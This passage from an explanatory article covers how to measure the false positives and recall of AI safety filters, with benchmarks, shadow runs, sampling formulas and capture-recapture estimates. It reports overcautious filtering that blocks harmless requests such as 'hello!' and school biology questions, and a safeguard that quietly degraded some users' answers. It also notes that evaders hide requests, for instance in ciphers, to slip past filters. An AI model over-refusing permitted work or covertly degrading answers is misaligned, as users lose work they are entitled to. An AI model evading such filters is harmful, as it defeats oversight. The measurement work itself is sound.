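A grader can also score well overall but fail on one subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders disagreed more on some types of harm and some criteria than on others. Such systematic errors matter more than random ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models hardly changed, but notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. If a grader labelled every vaccine question as forbidden, any filter that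 made the same mistake would score too high, however many items the test had.

### When false labels outnumber true ones

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the invented service and wrongly mark 0.5% of the permitted ones as forbidden, which is a low error rate by the standards of the studies above. The sample contains about 1 forbidden exchange and 9,999 permitted ones. The exchanges labelled forbidden therefore include about 50 that are permitted and 1 that is forbidden.

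Anyone who measured recall on this pile would reject a good filter. The filter would probably flag the one real case and rightly pass nearly all of the other 50, so its recall would appear to be about 2%. Prevalence would appear to be 0.51%, about fifty times the true figure.

The easiest remedy is to have an expert recheck the 51 exchanges in the pile, which would take an afternoon. Having a second reviewer label every exchange would leave only 0.005² × 9,999, or about 0.25 false labels, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In practice, the same confusing exchange is likely to mislead both.

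There is also a standard statistical correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an item can end up in the pile. Let θ be the true prevalence and p the share of items that reviewers mark as forbidden. Let q₁ be the share of forbidden items they mark correctly (sensitivity) and q₀ the share of permitted items they mark correctly (specificity). Then:

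p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the true labels and the second the false ones. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to model graders and estimates q₀ and q₁ from examples that people have also labelled.

If the invented reviewers recognise 95% of forbidden exchanges, the expected p is 0.50945%, and the formula gives (0.0050945 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ 0.945, or 0.01%, which is the true prevalence. But p varies from sample to sample. Reviewers could easily mark 44 items in one sample and 58 in the next. With 44, the corrected prevalence is −0.06%, which is impossible, and with 58 it is 0.08%, about eight times the true value.

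The formula is also extremely sensitive to q₀. If the true specificity were 99.4% but the owner assumed 99.5%, the formula would give a prevalence of about 0.12%, twelve times the real one. Estimating q₀ to within 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 1.9 million exchanges known for certain to be harmless.

Published attempts have failed in the same way. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader in production that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the grader reports no defects, p is zero and the formula can't return a positive number. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the grader had a specificity of 91/94, so the correction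 is valid only if the grader marks at least 3.2% of items. Below that, the researchers set the estimate to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies another problem. When a grader does little better than chance, the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is close to zero, so small errors in the numerator produce very large errors in the estimate.

The correction works well when forbidden exchanges are common among those reviewed. Of the 1,090 exchanges the invented filter flags each day, 90 are truly forbidden. The same reviewers would mark about 86 of those as forbidden, along with about 5 of the 1,000 false positives, so even the uncorrected count of 91 is nearly right. However, reviewers may make more mistakes on flagged exchanges than on ordinary ones, because flagged exchanges tend to look suspicious. The formula assumes constant error rates, so the owner should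 estimate q₀ and q₁ on flagged exchanges before applying it to them.

### What public benchmarks show

Someone choosing among openly available filters will probably start with published comparisons. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the largest considered here, tested 14 filters on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe, covering subjects such as violence, harassment and self-harm. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is five times its size, caught 25%. The study found no meaningful correlation between a filter's size and its recall.

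The labels limit what we can conclude from these figures. About 85% of the prompts, including every safe one, come from a single collection, RealToxicityPrompts. Another automated system, Perspective, had scored that collection for toxicity, and the researchers labelled any prompt scoring above 0.5 unsafe. For most of the set, recall therefore measures agreement with Perspective. More than half of the "safe" prompts scored between 0.4 and 0.5, just under the threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its answers stayed the same. They found that the ranking of the leading filters remained stable.

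The researchers' decision to count Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe mattered as much. The filter outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". If they had counted "controversial" as safe, the filter's recall would have been 47%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) examined whether filters do as well on new prompts as on public ones. It tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of which Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Eight of the other filters also did worse on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 45.6 points.

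Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. Roughly 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so a filter that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to separate this effect from a change in recall. Llama Guard 3 (the 8B version) fell from 51.1% to 24.8% accuracy, but its recall was about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones, so it may not have got worse. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. The recall figures are estimates because the rows of the paper's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445.

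The collapse may have happened because the filter saw the public prompts in training, but Young accepts that he can't prove this. It may also have happened because he chose styles of attack that he expected to work. In one new prompt, somebody who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts (kappa 0.89), but many policies would permit that question, and a filter built for such a policy would be right to pass it.

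Young also found that scores could depend heavily on the wording of the instructions around each prompt. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored between 48.6% and 69.3% across different wordings, while Qwen3Guard varied by only one point. Two other filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict. A test therefore has to use the exact instructions the owner will deploy, and has to record replies that aren't verdicts.

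Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four filters on 1,100 harmful medical queries, which people with a medical background had checked and rewritten, and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. ShieldGemma-2B took part in all three studies:

| Study | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 45% | 12% |
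| Young | 45% | 6% |
| Li and colleagues | 95% | 5% |

GPT-OSS Safeguard varied even more. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 38% in the study by Harsh and colleagues and 87% on prompts in *TRACE*. Owners can't predict from any of these figures how a filter will perform on their own service, but they can use them to shortlist filters to test on its traffic.

### Does recall matter most?

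Ranking filters by recall alone doesn't work, because a filter that flagged everything would come first with 100%. Harsh and colleagues rank filters this way, calling recall the primary metric for safety because a miss is more dangerous than a false positive, which is often true for a single exchange. On their test set, a filter that flagged everything would even have a higher F1 score than 8 of the 14 real filters, since more than half of the items are unsafe. Qwen Guard, which they rank first, flagged 46% of the safe items. Many of those were borderline, so the figure should be lower on ordinary traffic, but their ranking doesn't take false positives into account at all.

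The medical study gives a better idea of the consequences. The table below uses its counts, because the printed recall figures for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma don't match them. The last two columns apply the rates to a service with the same volume and prevalence as the invented filter.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Caught per day (of 100) | Wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
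| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 99 | 74,000 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 96.6% | 3.8% | 97 | 38,000 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.9% | 5.3% | 95 | 53,000 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 46 | 2,000 |

Llama Guard has the highest recall. It catches two more harmful queries a day than Granite Guardian but blocks 36,000 more harmless ones. Few medical services would accept that trade, and some might not accept the 38,000 harmless queries that Granite Guardian blocks either. OpenAI's filter blocks far fewer harmless queries but misses more than half of the harmful ones. Exam questions differ from what patients type, so the real numbers would differ too, but recall alone could settle the choice only if the false positive rates were wrong by a very large factor.

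The value of the extra recall also depends on the protected model. Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered only 1.6% of the harmful queries unsafely without a filter. Llama Guard cut this to 0.1%, but it blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 queries to prevent about 17 unsafe answers. The score for safe and useful replies, such as directing somebody to a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 because the filter replaced nearly all of them with refusals. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model in the same study, answered 61.8% of the harmful queries unsafely without a filter, so the same blocking could prevent several hundred unsafe answers.

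## Measuring false positives on real traffic

A service's traffic, along with the filter's recall and false positive rate, determines what share of flags a reviewer will find correct and how often the filter will interrupt an ordinary user. Test-set results alone can't predict either, so the owner has to finish the measurement on real traffic.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share π of all traffic is forbidden and the filter flags r of it, so correct flags make up rπ of traffic. The remaining 1 − π is permitted and the filter flags f of that, so false positives make up f(1 − π). Precision is therefore:

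precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

The hypothetical filter has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001. The table shows the formula's results for a million exchanges at four prevalences.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the invented service) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
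| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When forbidden exchanges are already rare and become rarer, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of false positives hardly changes because nearly all the traffic was already permitted.

Dividing correct flags by false ones gives a quicker version of the sum:

correct flags ÷ false positives = (r ÷ f) × (π ÷ (1 − π))

This filter's ratio of recall to false positive rate, r ÷ f, is 900. If there is one forbidden exchange for every 9,999 permitted ones, multiplying those odds by 900 gives 900 correct flags for every 9,999 false ones, or about 1 to 11. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, the filter would need a ratio of about 10,000. At 90% recall, that means a false positive rate of 0.009%, about one-eleventh of its current 0.1%.

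A balanced test set hides differences of this size. Suppose a rival filter has the same recall but a false positive rate of 1%. On a set that is half forbidden, its precision is 98.9% against the invented filter's 99.9%, so the two look almost equal. On the invented service, the rival would wrongly flag about 10,000 exchanges a day instead of 1,000. A small balanced set might not show any difference, since on 500 permitted items the rival would average about five false positives and the invented filter 0.5.

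Even a test set with a smaller share of harmful items can mislead. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a filter trained for the Mandarin used in Taiwan. On 665 test prompts, a fifth of them harmful, the filter's precision was 99.2%. The paper also reports finding 48 harmful prompts in one of its data sources, a set of 21,012 distinct prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot. That is about 0.23%, though the real share may be higher because automatic screening decided which prompts people labelled. At a prevalence of 0.23%, the same error rates would give a precision of only about one half. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate comes from a single error on 532 harmless prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 1.1%, which would put precision between 87% and 17%.

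### Running the filter in shadow

A filter in shadow deployment only records its decisions, so users don't lose answers to its false positives. They also don't rephrase and resend requests because it blocked them, which would inflate the count. The existing filter should stay on during this time because the new one isn't protecting anyone. When the existing filter blocks a request, the new one has no answer to read, so the owner should count those exchanges separately.

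Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A linear probe scored every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a retrained version of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system combined the two scores for those exchanges and flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges.

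Escalation uses only computing time, so the 5.5% doesn't burden users. In a system with several stages, the owner should count false positives at the stage that affects the user.

The 0.05% flag rate means 500 flags in a million exchanges, so there can't be more than 500 false positives. But it doesn't determine precision or recall. If all 500 flags were wrong, both would be zero. If the traffic contained 100 forbidden exchanges and the same number of flags caught all of them, precision would be 20% and recall 100%. An owner who knows the prevalence can also put an upper limit on precision, which can't exceed prevalence divided by flag rate.

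A public dataset is a poor substitute for real traffic. Researchers set an earlier Anthropic classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged 0.038% of production traffic. The timing of a shadow run matters too. A December run includes the holidays, when fewer students ask about coursework, so the owner of a biology filter would also want data from some weeks of term.

### Reading a sample of the flags

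Somebody has to read some of the flagged exchanges to turn a flag rate into a false positive rate. The hypothetical filter produces about 32,700 flags in 30 days. The owner draws 400 of them at random, and reviewers label each one as forbidden, permitted but inside the safety margin, or permitted and outside it. The reviewers shouldn't see the filter's scores. Mixing in some unflagged exchanges also helps, because reviewers who know that every exchange was flagged may start to see harm in all of them.

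| Label | Number in sample | Share of flags (95% interval) | Implied number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 33 | 6–11% | 65–124 |
| Permitted, inside the margin | 257 | 59–69% | 648–750 |
| Permitted, outside the margin | 110 | 23–32% | 254–350 |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw. If an owner repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. These come from the Wilson formula, where p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

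(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the owner had proved that errors never happen.

The sample leaves precision uncertain by a factor of almost two, but it measures the false positive rate very well. Of the 400 flags, 367 were false, which implies between 966 and 1,025 false positives a day, or 0.097% to 0.103% of permitted exchanges. Reading 400 flags is enough to show that the rate is below the 0.15% allowed by the written requirement, because all the filter's false positives are among its flags. The 20,000 typical permitted exchanges in the owner's test set would not be enough, since they would yield only about 20 errors and an interval from 0.06% to just over 0.15%. The false positives outside the margin are between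 0.025% and 0.035% of permitted exchanges, which is within the 0.05% limit.

These intervals don't allow for reviewers' mistakes. They also assume that each flag is a separate event, but a single fault can produce hundreds of flags. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), a report in The Register, describes how Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session when Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, used it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session, he had typed only "hello!".

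Hyrax (2026), a company blog, adds that this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of the tools he had connected. One name contained "Global Burden of Disease". He made this diagnosis as a user, without access to the system's internals, but it would explain why the flag kept coming back.

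Reviewers need to see everything the filter received, because a reviewer who saw only "hello!" would probably attribute the flag to random error. The owner should also calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole accounts instead of single flags, so that hundreds of flags from one user's recurring fault don't count as independent observations.

### Privacy limits on reading logs

Most of the people whose conversations reviewers read will have done nothing wrong. In the invented sample, 367 of the 400 flagged exchanges were innocent. Halving the width of the intervals would require reading about 1,600 exchanges, nearly 1,500 of them innocent. The owner should decide how narrow the intervals need to be, and reviewers should read only as many exchanges as that requires.

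In its June 2026 launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it was changing its data retention rules to keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and other companies' platforms. It promised to use the data only for safety purposes, which include finding false positives. It also promised to log every time a person looked at the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

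Deletion protects users but limits what the owner can measure. Reviewers have to finish reading and settle their disagreements within the 30 days, after which the owner has only labels and counts. The owner can't run a new version of the filter on last quarter's traffic to see whether it makes fewer mistakes. To get around this, the owner can ask some users for permission to keep their exchanges, or have experts write new ones that reproduce whatever triggered the filter.

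Retaining data can also make the logged traffic less representative. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some organisations that evaluated Fable 5 withheld their own prompts because of the retention rule. If customers with confidential work did the same, the logs would no longer represent them, and they may well include the chemists and security engineers whom the filter is most likely to flag by mistake.

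If a contract forbids reading a customer's exchanges, the owner can still count how many are flagged. The flag rate is an upper limit on the share of that customer's exchanges that are wrongly flagged. If one customer's rate is far above everyone else's, it is worth asking that customer for permission to look further.

### From exchanges to sessions

A rate of 0.1% per exchange means one false positive in a thousand. People use these systems in sessions, though, and the filter gets a new chance to make a mistake at every step. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n exchanges is:

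1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false positive rate per exchange, f, is 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1% in a session of 10 exchanges, 5% in a session of 50 and 39% in a session of 500. Long sessions are normal when a model writes software by itself, and *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) confirms that Fable 5's checks run on every request.

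Errors that share a cause are not independent. If whatever triggers the filter is present throughout a session, as Famulare's tool names were, the filter might flag all 50 exchanges or none. An average false positive rate of 0.1% per exchange would then mean that 0.1% of sessions had 50 false flags each and the rest had none. Depending on how tightly the errors cluster, between 0.1% and 5% of 50-exchange sessions could have a false flag.

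When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The table gives the flag rate per exchange that would produce a session rate of exactly 5% for sessions of different lengths, assuming flags are independent.

| Exchanges per session | Flag rate per exchange |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

Anthropic's statement could therefore describe a filter that flags about as rarely as the invented one or one that flags fifty times as often. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the Sonnet 4.5 shadow run, which is a rate per query. At 0.05% per exchange, a session of 50 exchanges would have a 2.5% chance of being flagged at least once.

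The 5% figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, so at most 5% of sessions had a false positive. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer. The figure also dates from June, and Anthropic has since retrained the cyber classifier, which now flags harmless coding more often, and the biology classifier, which now flags much less.

A single flag can also affect more than one exchange. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that once a flag moves a conversation to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. If nobody switched back, a flag rate of 0.1% per exchange would put about 2.5% of exchanges in 50-exchange sessions on the weaker model. Switching back may not help, because the request that set off the classifier is still in the conversation and can set it off again.

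Kilo, which makes an AI coding tool, measured the effect on its own benchmark. Opus served 861 of 5,408 steps, about one in six. It served every step in 53 sessions, one of which was 31 steps long. If each step had an independent one-in-six chance of going to Opus, a session like that would essentially never happen. But Kilo counted steps served by Opus rather than flags, and a single flag at the start could account for a whole session. Kilo also warns that its rate is higher than the rate across all of Anthropic's customers because its tasks lean towards debugging and code review.

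### Groups that an average hides

A filter that flags fewer than 5% of all sessions could still flag every session from a group that makes up less than 5% of sessions. To find such a group, the owner has to calculate the false positive rate separately for each topic, language, product and type of user.

Suppose that biology students and teachers account for 2,000 of the invented service's permitted exchanges each day, and for 600 of the 1,000 false positives.

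| Group | Permitted exchanges per day | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology students and teachers | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 997,900 | 400 | 0.04% |
| All users | 999,900 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If errors were independent, a biology student would have a 97% chance of at least one false flag in a session of ten exchanges. The filter still meets its written requirement, which limits only the average, so an owner who cares about these users needs to write a separate limit for them. The owner also needs the column of permitted exchanges, because biology users' false positive rate depends on how much permitted traffic they send as well as on their 60% share of false positives.

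The early reports about Fable 5 fit this pattern. Claburn quotes an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" counted as a biosecurity risk, and cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users. With that many users, even a small percentage could generate many complaints. Complaints can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because nobody counts the users who had no trouble, but they do suggest which groups to sample.

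The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small systematic test from the same month. The test put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same set-up, so the set-up probably didn't cause the blocks.

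| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 28% to 45%, but the rate is specific to this mix of subjects. It was 72% across the four subjects with any blocks and zero in the other four, so a different choice of subjects could have produced almost any figure in between. Results also depended on content in other tests of the same model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a chart published with the article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

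Fifteen questions are also too few to compare subjects closely. The write-up emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but if it blocked both at the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The confidence interval for virology's block rate runs from 48% to 89%. The questions came from exams and passed through a single client, and people who chat with a model about biology may phrase things differently. The author also cautions that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the result holds only for when the test was run.

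Whether the 43 blocks were errors depends on which policy they are judged against. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles need to recover after intense exercise. Neither would help an attacker, so under a policy on dangerous biology they are false positives. But Anthropic had announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would temporarily fall back, so the classifier was doing roughly what it had been set to do. Bricken and colleagues give a narrower scope, "lab methods or molecular mechanisms", which might cover a blocked question about the electron transport chain but not the one about giraffes.

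Interventions can be concentrated in a small share of organisations, as Anthropic's own estimate for a different safeguard on Fable 5 shows. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a plan to quietly degrade answers to prompts that appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated, in a figure Claburn quotes, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests or more, though the share would be smaller if they are unusually large customers. Their staff couldn't have reported mistakes, because they wouldn't have known that answers were being degraded. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the intervention visible,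 and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Obvious categories, such as language, can be too coarse. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it partly on Mandarin. When Chu and colleagues tested it in its strict setting, it wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless Taiwanese prompts, and 18 of the 21 were about politics. One prompt asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A breakdown by language would have mixed the Taiwanese prompts with Mandarin from everywhere else. The filters in the study had false positive rates ranging from 0.2% to 7% on the same prompts.

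Two filters with the same overall flag rate can also flag one group's harmless requests at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate classifiers to flag WildChat traffic at the same rate, 0.1%, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Comparing only the overall rates would have missed this difference.

Splitting the data further also produces more misleading results. With forty groups, about two of the 95% intervals will miss the true value, and the groups that look worst will include some whose measured rates are high only by chance. The owner should choose the groups before looking at the results, or check any surprising result on a fresh sample.

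Each group's false positive rate also needs the right denominator. Anthropic now charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for requests its cyber classifier blocks at that stage. Its reason is that biology is among the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. If that rate is a share of all permitted requests, it could be low simply because few people ask about biology. A biologist would want to know how often the classifier blocks permitted biology questions, particularly now that Anthropic charges for these early blocks.

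## Estimating how much harmful traffic gets through

Reviewers can measure precision by reading a sample of the flagged exchanges. To measure recall, they also have to find the forbidden exchanges the filter missed. The invented service has 10 of these among 998,910 unflagged exchanges each day, or about one in 100,000. If reviewers read 7,000 unflagged exchanges at random, they would have only about a one in fifteen chance of finding a miss.

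Owners can improve their estimate in several ways without reading more traffic. Each way depends on an assumption about the harmful traffic the classifier misses, and some of those assumptions are hard to check.

### Sampling by score

Misses should be more common among exchanges that score just under the threshold, because the filter nearly flagged them. Suppose 10,000 of the day's unflagged exchanges fall just under the threshold and contain 8 of the 10 misses. The owner doesn't know about those 8 but can see the scores, so they ask reviewers to read a larger share of these exchanges than of the rest.

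| Unflagged traffic | Exchanges | Misses (unknown to the owner) | Exchanges reviewed | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 10,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 5 misses |
| The rest | 988,910 | 2 | 5,000 | about 198 misses |

Reviewers read one in five of the exchanges just under the threshold, so each miss they find there stands for five. In general, if a part holds N exchanges and reviewers find x misses among the n they read, then:

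estimated misses in that part = x × N ÷ n

The owner adds up the estimates for all the parts. On average, reviewers will find 1.6 of the 8 misses, and 1.6 × 5 is 8, so the method is right on average. But on a single day the estimate can only be a multiple of 5, and on about one day in six the reviewers will find no misses and the estimate will be 0.

The weights can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the reviewers find two misses just under the threshold and none in the rest of the sample. The weighted estimate is 10 misses. An owner who treated the 7,000 exchanges as one random sample would get 2 × 998,910 ÷ 7,000, or about 285.

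The reviewers can also read all 1,090 of the day's flags and find the 90 correct ones. The estimated recall is then 90 ÷ (90 + 10), or 90%. The true recall is also 90%, but the match is partly luck, because the estimate assumes all ten misses were just under the threshold, and only eight were.

### What finding nothing proves

The estimate of 90% counts the rest of the traffic as free of misses because reviewers found none in 5,000 exchanges. They would probably have found none even if it held hundreds. If a share p of exchanges are forbidden, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is:

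(1 − p)ⁿ

When a random sample of n contains no harmful cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 5,000 exchanges, the limit is 0.06%. Applied to 988,910 exchanges, it allows about 593 misses. The lowest recall consistent with the sample is therefore:

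90 ÷ (90 + 10 + 593) ≈ 13%

After reading 7,000 unflagged exchanges, the owner estimates recall at 90% but can only be confident that it exceeds about 13%. The owner therefore can't tell from this sample whether the filter is excellent or terrible, although the lower bound doesn't mean that recall is likely to be near 13%.

The best estimate is also fragile. If reviewers had found one miss in the rest, it would have counted as 198 misses and lowered the estimated recall to 30%. Wrongly labelling one harmless item as a miss would have the same effect, so an expert should recheck every miss found in this part before anyone multiplies it.

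Reading more exchanges improves the estimate slowly. If reviewers repeat the exercise every day for 30 days and never find a miss in the rest of the traffic, they will have read 150,000 of its roughly 29.7 million exchanges. The rule of three again allows about 593 misses, but now for the whole month. The filter caught 2,700 forbidden exchanges over that month, and the sampling just under the threshold points to about 240 misses. Recall is then at least 2,700 ÷ (2,700 + 240 + 593), or about 76%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 240. This is still below the 85% in the written requirement. At a minute per exchange, reading the unflagged samples takes 3,500 hours, and nearly all of them are innocent people's conversations.

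A developer who claims 95% recall on a rare kind of harmful traffic almost certainly didn't measure it by randomly sampling live traffic. The figure probably comes from a collection of exchanges already known to be forbidden. It can still be useful, but its meaning depends on how the developer found or wrote those exchanges.

Sampling by score also works badly for the misses that should worry an owner most. A harmful request in a cipher the filter can't decode may score as low as a harmless one. People who try to evade the filter are trying to lower its score, so the requests they get through may score far below the threshold. The owner can instead divide the traffic by something other than the filter's score, such as another classifier's score or whether the account has broken rules before. With any division, reviewers must read some exchanges from every part, because the formula can't estimate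 misses in a part nobody sampled.

A two-stage filter already divides traffic into exchanges that the first stage escalates and those it doesn't. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran in shadow deployment, a probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The escalated exchanges that the second classifier passed are a good place to look for misses. But the rest of the traffic never reached the second classifier, so sampling only escalated exchanges would reveal nothing about the probe's misses.

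### Using a second detector

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many forbidden exchanges a filter receives.

The owner runs a second detector on the same day's traffic, and reviewers confirm which of its flags are correct. Suppose the filter found 90 forbidden exchanges, the second detector found 60, and 54 of them are on both lists. The filter caught 54 of the second detector's 60, or 90%. If those 60 are typical of all forbidden exchanges, the filter's recall is 90%, and the total is:

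90 × 60 ÷ 54 = 100

The two lists together contain 96 different exchanges, so about 4 more escaped both detectors. The owner got this estimate without reading all million exchanges. The second detector doesn't have to be good, and this one has a recall of only 60%.

With only 60 exchanges, the 95% interval for the filter's recall runs from about 80% to 95%. A month of data would narrow it. The method's main weakness is that it assumes the detectors' misses are independent, and more data would not fix that.

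If both detectors tend to miss the same exchanges, their lists overlap too much and the recall estimate is too high. For example, another service might have lists with the same lengths and overlap, but also receive 50 forbidden requests a day in a cipher that neither detector can read. The formula would still give a total of 100 and a recall of 90%, when the true total is 150 and the true recall is 60%.

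Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show how large this error can be. The company's monitor checks the user's prompt and the model's answer. On a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, the prompt check caught 74.9%, the answer check 79.8%, and the whole system 80.6%. If the last figure counts cases that either check caught, and all three cover the same cases, then both checks caught 74.1%. Someone who had only the two lists of caught cases would divide 74.1 by 79.8 and conclude that the prompt check had a recall of 93%, when it was 75%. They would also estimate that both checks together had missed fewer than one case in a thousand, although the checks had missed nearly one in five.

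The same pattern appears in biology, but it is weaker. The prompt check caught 87.7% of cases, the answer check 89.7% and the whole system 94.8%. Using capture-recapture, we would estimate that about 0.4% of cases escaped both checks, but the true figure was 5.2%.

Two checks that each read one half of the same conversation are a poor choice for this method. The second detector should use different information from the first, such as account behaviour if the filter reads text. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably share blind spots, even if different companies built them. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report for self-assessment is a recall estimate of this kind and depends on the same assumption.

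The estimate of recall can also be too low. This happens if the owner builds the second detector specifically to find what the filter misses, because the two will then overlap too little. It also happens if reviewers wrongly confirm some of the second detector's flags, because exchanges the filter was right to pass are then counted as misses. Both detectors also have to run on the same traffic. A second detector that runs only on long conversations can't be used to estimate the filter's recall on short ones.

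### Working back from prevalence

An owner who knew the total number of forbidden exchanges from another source could divide the number of correct flags by it to get the share the classifier catches. OpenAI estimates something close to this total before it releases a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. These are answers the model would produce without any filter, so some of them would not reach users.

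OpenAI tested the method by simulating the previous model on its own traffic and comparing the predicted rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. That is good for a forecast but too imprecise to calculate recall. If the owner of the invented filter estimated the 100 forbidden exchanges with an error of that size, the estimate could be 83 or 120. An estimate of 83 would give a recall of 108%, which is impossible, and an estimate of 120 would give 75%.

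Labelling errors add to this, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. It also used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. People planning something harmful may be more likely to opt out.

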